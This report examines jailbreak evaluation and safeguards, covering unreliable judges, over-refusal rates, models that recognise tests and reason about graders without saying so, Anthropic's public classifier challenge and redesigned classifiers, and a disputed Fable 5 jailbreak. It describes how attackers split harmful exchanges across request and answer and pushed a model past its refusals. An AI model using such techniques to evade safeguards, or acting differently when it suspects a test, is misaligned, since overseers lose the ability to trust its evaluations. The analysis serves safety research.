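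Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that this keyword matching can count an answer as a success even if it contains nothing useful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three open-weight models. For attacks written in languages with little training data, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following stricter marking instructions gave 2.7%.

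Keyword matching makes models look more vulnerable than they are, but language models used as judges often make them look safer by missing harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4%, although about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful.

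Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer, with the rest unchanged, reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose judges' correct verdicts. A model that begins by declining and then helps anyway could therefore score as safe. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found a related fault in four small graders that can run on a single graphics processor. They labelled answers that complied with harmful requests as merely evasive. These graders agreed with leading models on 66.7% to 83.2% of answers, which might have seemed good enough to anyone who didn't check which answers they disagreed on.

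A judge can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence it is testing. Rando and colleagues warn that if a company blocks answers with a filter that resembles the judge, the defence may score almost perfectly despite letting those answers through.

Researchers have ways to limit these errors. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Anthropic models, used the same panel of five judges for all three and counted a success only when at least four agreed. Using the same panel makes the comparison between models fairer, though the strict threshold may miss some successful attacks. The problem mostly disappears when success is an observable action, because a program can check, for example, whether an assistant sent a forbidden email. Anthropic's browser test for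 Opus 5 used this kind of check. No such check exists for whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a poisoner, and people without expert knowledge struggle to judge that too.

### Refusing too much

An attack success rate can also fall because a model has started refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests of Claude as a programming assistant, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37% versus 89.00%) but completed fewer legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses (91.55% versus 99.82%). Sonnet 5 looks safer if only the malicious requests are counted. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often.

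The two well-known figures for the Constitutional Classifiers are easy to misuse because they come from different versions. The version that withstood 3,000 hours of attack refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The 4.4% attack success rate belongs to a later version, whose refusal rate on harmless conversations was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's. Neither version was shown to have both the 3,000-hour result and the low refusal rate.

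Averages can hide the harm from over-blocking as well as the success of attacks. Refusing an extra 0.38% of all conversations is a small increase overall, but if most of those refusals fall on chemists, a chemist may find the model close to useless.

Companies can fairly answer that some over-blocking is justified when the possible harm is severe. Anthropic described the safety margin on Opus 5.5 as temporarily wider because of the model's abilities, and said it was working to reduce false alarms.

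### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic found awareness of being tested in Fable 5. This matters most for audits of a model's own conduct, but it could affect any test in which the model decides whether to refuse.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that the model regarded the audit as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

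A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than several recent models did, and the company did not know why. Using internal tools, Anthropic still found cases in which the model was thinking about a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

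The concern that a model may behave more safely when it detects a test is weaker for jailbreaks. An obviously harmful request looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, and a model that becomes wary in both cases is behaving as intended. A screening classifier also applies the same check to everyone. The concern is stronger when a test looks artificial in ways that a real attack would not.

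### Companies that mark their own work

A company that publishes an attack success rate has usually chosen the test, run it or paid for it, and decided how to present the result. This can mislead even if the company is honest, because with several benchmarks, settings and ways of counting to choose from, some combination will probably look good.

Changes in reporting make the problem harder to see. The prompt-injection chart for Opus 4.5 showed the attack success rate within 1, 10 and 100 tries. The chart for Opus 5, based on a newer benchmark, stops at 15. Anthropic had a sensible reason, since the new benchmark separates models better at low numbers of tries, but readers can no longer see the rate at 100. Earlier system cards also reported a live contest in which people attacked the latest model, but the contest for Opus 5 was not ready when its card came out.

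Outsiders can't easily repeat the work either. Rando and colleagues observe that companies update their systems without notice, so two researchers who test a model a month apart may be testing different versions of it.

In Anthropic's defence, its own card reports the 13 broken coding scenarios beside the more flattering 0.56%. Publishing such results gives reporters more to quote against it than they would have against a rival that published nothing. When the security firm PromptArmor got Anthropic's Cowork product to leak private data, VentureBeat linked the demonstration to success rates that Anthropic had disclosed.

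Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment with internal records. Mythos 5 rated the draft honest but flagged that it played down measurements of overconfident claims, and Anthropic revised it. This kind of check helps catch omissions, but it is hardly independent. Outside testers who choose their own attacks and publish without the company's approval provide better evidence, if they have enough access.

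### Scores that rise with general ability

Some safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety, and tried to measure how often it was possible.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the direction along which the models' results differed most, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means identical rankings and 0% means no relation. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the group treated correlations below 40% as low.

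| Benchmark | What it was meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
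| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability, but the more capable models in this sample tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak, so a company that lowered its attack success rate in 2024 had probably done more than train a bigger model. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If stronger models really repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the cause. The objection is to crediting such gains to special safety work, and to overlooking that the same models also scored higher on knowledge relevant to weapons.

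These findings describe models that are now old, and the jailbreak tests reused attacks developed on other models. Results from 2026 no longer fit one pattern. On Anthropic's newer prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two. Yet in the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against the highly capable Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. At least one of the old overlaps has become uncontroversial. Ren and colleagues had to argue that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions used in research on supervising AI, measured capability, but by November 2025 Willison was citing it as an ordinary benchmark for new models.

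### Is 99% a failing grade?

Security practitioners often reject the idea of an acceptable attack success rate. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of prompt injections in a computer-use test, or 89% with added safeguards. Willison thought one attack in ten getting through was still very bad and wrote, "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." An attacker only has to use the one attack in 100 that works. Willison therefore advises developers to design software assuming that a motivated attacker will eventually fool the model.

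The reply, which is in line with Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5, is that making attacks harder has value even if some still succeed. If a company cuts the success rate per try from 4.4% to 0.44%, and tries are independent, an attacker needs about 227 tries on average instead of 23. If each failure also has a 10% chance of permanently losing the attacker the account, the chance of succeeding before losing it falls from about 32% to 4%. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

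An imperfect safeguard may also be better than the alternative. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to supervise a programming assistant and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the participants refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but pointed out that 11% of such commands would still get through.

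Which side is more persuasive depends on the attack. Someone trying to jailbreak a model usually needs an account, which the company can monitor and close. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page needs no account, and the page may reach any number of assistants. If a million assistants read the page and 0.1% follow the injected instructions, the attacker has a thousand victims from a single attempt. Willison's standard was a response to prompt injection, where it is most convincing. His practical advice is to keep assistants away from data and tools that could do serious damage, so that a successful attack does less harm.

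## What happened when Anthropic asked the public to break its safeguards?

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone with a web browser try to break its new Constitutional Classifiers. The system held for five days before one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published the results, then a redesigned system in January 2026, so the case shows how much a public test adds to a company's own figures.

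### How the classifiers work

Anthropic first writes a list of what the classifiers should block and allow, which it calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, for example, the list forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and rewords these, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, adds harmless conversations from contractors, and trains two classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

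The list of harmless subjects helps classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Classifiers that Anthropic trained without the examples based on this list caught far fewer attacks at the same false-alarm limit.

One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the model is still writing it, because chatbots display text as they produce it. After each token (a word or part of a word), this second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A stopped answer cannot resume, so what matters in practice is the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, so Anthropic trained on a mixture,

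p(t) = (1 − ω)·s(t) + ω·max(s(1), …, s(t)),

where s(t) is the estimate after token t and ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. Some harmful text can still appear before the classifier stops an answer. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, this happened in 1.17% of cases.

### The evidence before the challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic's best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with an uncertainty range of 3,242 to 7,417. The better-known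 figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of that range.

Nobody got answers to all ten questions, but nine reports answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic also argued that many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because they were general laboratory chemistry that happened to match the marking scheme.

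The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the later version, Anthropic used a smaller model for the classifiers, expanded the list of harmless subjects, and covered only chemical weapons. The 4.4% success rate comes from an automated test of this version with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Tuning may account for part of the difference, because Anthropic had set the thresholds to catch as many of the jailbreaks in its own dataset as it could within limits on false alarms.

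The later version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations, was too small to distinguish from chance. The narrower subject probably helped keep refusals low, since a version made with the same improved method but covering the prototype's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The classifiers affected chemistry questions more, blocking an extra 3.4% of those from ordinary users and 26% of a set of very hard ones.

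Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because of how it expects an amateur to misuse a model. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. As an illustration, Anthropic supposed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Its most successful participant's results suggested that an attacker might get full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

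0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

In this calculation, safeguards cut the chance of finishing a 50-step attempt from about 8% to about two in a million, but for a five-step attempt the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. The calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attempt, whereas a real person could ask again. Anthropic acknowledged this and did not present the calculation as an estimate of real risk.

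### Seven days in February

The public challenge ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025, and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with an unprotected model's and told participants whether they had passed the level. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that a fault in the website let some people advance on the first day without breaking the safeguards. One of them was a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator.

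The challenge drew 13,960 people, who spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one level. Those participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours.

On February 9, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found", as The Decoder (2025) reported. By the time the challenge closed the next day, four entrants had passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak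 Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It also rewarded the two successful entrants who won neither prize, which brought the total paid to $55,000.

### How people read the result

Anthropic concluded that the classifiers could reduce the risk, especially when combined with other measures. It argued that the challenge had been easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them.

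Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led the research team, as saying that the question was how much effort a jailbreak took, and that enough effort "deters a lot of people". He had not promised an unbreakable system, and one universal jailbreak in a week is tolerable by his standard. It is still an instructive failure when judged against the announcement's title, in which Anthropic promised a defence against universal jailbreaks.

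Some specialists were impressed by the original paper. Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, said the method was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries" in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). His comment appeared on the day the challenge opened, before the outcome was known. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a research digest, named the paper its paper of the month.

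Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's argument about long processes only partly answers this objection, because it applies to an amateur who needs help throughout. An attacker with some training may need only one or two answers. Anthropic later moved somewhat closer to Willison's view. In its 2026 paper, the main measure of robustness is how many "high-risk vulnerabilities" testers find per thousand attempts, meaning attacks that get the model to answer at least six of eight questions in sufficient detail.

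Others complained that the work was unpaid. Anthropic had announced no prizes when the challenge opened, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quoted a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward" to increase its profits. Anthropic added prizes two days later, without giving a reason in its post. The $55,000 averages about $15 an hour over the 3,700 hours, but four entrants received all of it. The earlier invitation-only bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour.

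Participants also supplied data. Anthropic called their contribution invaluable and said it would use the findings to improve later classifiers. It published only totals and a short list of the kinds of strategy that had worked. Outside researchers could not use these to check the grading or to test other companies' safeguards against the same attacks. But releasing the full conversations would have exposed working jailbreaks and some of the dangerous answers they produced.

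At least one winner, Asanova, praised the "high return on investment for collaborative efforts" in a statement published by HackerOne, which helped to run the challenge and sells such programmes. In May 2025 Anthropic went back to inviting participants and explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that this let it give them timely feedback.

### The redesigned system

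Further testing exposed a flaw in the design. One classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer, and attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. In about 695,000 attempts, they found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these were universal, and the attackers reported that finding them took an average of 27 hours.

Such attacks also make the model less competent. When Anthropic tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Anthropic was not very reassured, because the gap between the two suggested that attackers could develop others that harmed the answers less.

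In January 2026 Anthropic introduced a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. It uses a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This makes harmful exchanges harder to disguise but costs 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so Anthropic put a cheaper check in front of it. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the check only passes suspicious conversations on for a closer look.

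In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a stands for the internal numbers, w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe costs almost nothing. Anthropic calculated that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

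During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a flag. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the old design, the two intermediate steps and the final system. The computing cost is relative to the old design.

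| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

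The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic put the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the version it announced in 2025.

The drop in refusals is smaller than the announcement suggested. Anthropic described the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38% from the 2025 test. But the original classifiers refused only 0.073% of real traffic in their first week of deployment, so the final system cut refusals by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less. Anthropic measured the final system's rate in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system assessed real traffic without acting on its verdicts.

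The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker still. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. A result that good would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the system were as breakable as the old design, and about half the time if it were as robust as the two-stage system. Between tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in the new system's favour.

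Anthropic admitted several weaknesses. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Faults in the surrounding software can also work as jailbreaks, even when the classifiers work perfectly. During the first bounty, one such fault let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the cause.

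According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. UK AISI has reported that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed Constitutional Classifiers and against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The Anthropic classifiers in that attack may have been an earlier version than the final system.

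### What a public challenge can show

A public challenge is a good way to prove that a system can be broken. Anthropic did not choose the attackers, and it had announced in advance that it would publish any successes, so it could not quietly drop an embarrassing result. But Anthropic still decided what counted as a break. Four entrants obtained detailed answers to every question, and a reader who cares more about the answers than the elegance of the method could fairly count four breaks instead of one.

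The total hours are a poor measure of how hard the safeguards were to break. The winners had only a week, and the universal jailbreaks that attackers later found in the old design took about 27 hours each on average. But those times cover only the people who succeeded. Most of the 13,960 visitors did not get past the first question, and a typical would-be criminal may be more like them than the winners.

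The result would have been harder to interpret if nobody had won. The two-stage system withstood 569,000 attempts by people seeking a reward of up to $35,000, but experts with better tools then broke it. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may also prefer to keep it secret, and people who want a chemical weapon are unlikely to report their methods to HackerOne.

The challenge also put no price on over-blocking. A classifier that rejected every message would have won easily.

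## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn over a disputed jailbreak?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launching it, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The government issued the order after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Security experts disputed whether this was a jailbreak. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an extra classifier, and Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

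### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have access to much the same abilities, so Anthropic's June 9 claims about those safeguards mattered a good deal.

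Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak, but it disclosed that about 100,000 attempts in its bug bounty had produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, according to SC Media. In an internal test, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said most of the tasks in that test were simple and that it had seen no jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

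Users first complained about over-blocking and hidden limits on help with AI research, but within days others claimed that the safeguards were too weak. Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who had entered Anthropic's 2025 challenge, posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with Fable 5's supposed internal instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic called a familiar weakness of nearly all language models that does not disable the separate classifiers. Screenshots can't settle the dispute because Fable 5 passes some questions to Opus 4.8, and they don't prove which model wrote an answer. The leaked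 instructions matter less because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what they had found. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had started the tests on its own initiative, and a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

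On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Anthropic now needed a licence to export Fable or Mythos or to let any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees. US export rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

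By 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed independent account of Amazon's report. She runs Luta Security, created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in an article quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

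Moussouris explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had given Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

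She considered this ordinary defence. People who protect software have to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work, and she thought a model that helps them is behaving as it should. She also warned that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making Fable 5 worse at repairing software. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that the ability could also help an attacker, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

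Anthropic argued mainly by comparing Fable 5 with other models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, called the flaws minor and already known, and reported that other public models could find them without any bypass. On June 30, after more than two weeks of testing, Anthropic named three that had done so: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

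The June 30 post also disclosed a case that the first statement did not mention, in which Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

That detail makes it harder to call the episode routine. Programmers do write small exploits to check a repair, and this may be what Moussouris meant by scripts that test the fixes. But Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and it included writing exploits. By that standard, Fable 5 probably should not have produced the code, however harmless this example was.

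The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what someone else might get. The flaws in the report were simple enough for much weaker models to find, so Amazon's test could not show whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

Mowshowitz thought the order absurd and denied that there had been any jailbreak, but he offered an analogy for the other side. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying part is the escape. He also proposed settling the dispute with a test on valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the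 weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, the technique would give real uplift. Anthropic asserts that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes used the flaws from Amazon's report, which is a much easier test.

### The government's reasons

Most of what the public learned about the government's reasoning came from unnamed officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the administration had not published the order. Reuters reporters saw a copy, and *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both descriptions can be accurate,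 since Lutnick could name a general danger without explaining what prompted him to act that Friday.

The fullest public defence came the next day from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI. His post, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and they imposed the controls "reluctantly". Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so even the most detailed official version is partly second-hand.

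Sacks had a point about consistency. Anthropic had told the public that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so officials who believed that warning had reason to take a reported gap in them seriously.

The two sides' accounts of the refusal are compatible. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning, and that the company responded by arguing that other models could do the same thing. Officials had asked for a fix or a withdrawal, so they could reasonably call that response a refusal. Mowshowitz despised the order but thought Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards.

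It is less certain that the jailbreak was the main reason. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use and lacks the safeguards that Amazon's researchers allegedly bypassed. A flaw in Fable's safeguards doesn't explain why those organisations lost access to Mythos.

Anthropic and the government also had a history of distrust. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The administration later approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but The Washington Post reported that Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links with China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before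 Fable 5 launched.

Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports export limits on AI models in some circumstances, was unconvinced. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he cited the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether the decision was really based on objective security concerns. Most plausibly, the jailbreak prompted the order, and existing distrust led officials to choose such a drastic measure so quickly. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

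The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that Anthropic's customers send requests to the model over the internet without receiving a copy of it, and that the export rules do not cover this. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated. Mowshowitz guessed that it would have won in court, but that suing would have ended most of its hopes of a settlement.

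### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15, according to Kahn. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", because GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could review code similarly.

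Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. Many of them use other models at work, so their letter is good evidence of what those models can do, but it adds little to her account of what Amazon found.

The signatories defended Anthropic but also disagreed with it about Mythos 5. Anthropic maintains that the model finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other, while the signatories say it has no unique advantage. A jailbreak would matter less if they are right, because Fable 5's safeguards were protecting the public from less than Anthropic claimed. But if Anthropic is right, a jailbreak that reached those abilities would matter a great deal, and the company has to rely on its narrower argument that Amazon's technique didn't reach them.

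### The return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by June 16. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. The government eventually accepted much less. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

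In a brief public explanation, a post quoted by the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. By then the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

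The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure covers only one known attack.

The new classifier also does little to keep this particular help from attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. It does restore the boundary between Fable 5's public abilities and those reserved for Mythos customers, the subject of Sacks's complaint. Restoring it makes sense if the technique might have revealed more on harder code. But if Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to routine work, the classifier mostly adds inconvenience.

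Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the change left defenders working more slowly than attackers, who could use other models. She also expected other American companies to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar treatment.

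The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the center thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the Commerce Secretary to force the model off the market.

### What counts as a jailbreak?

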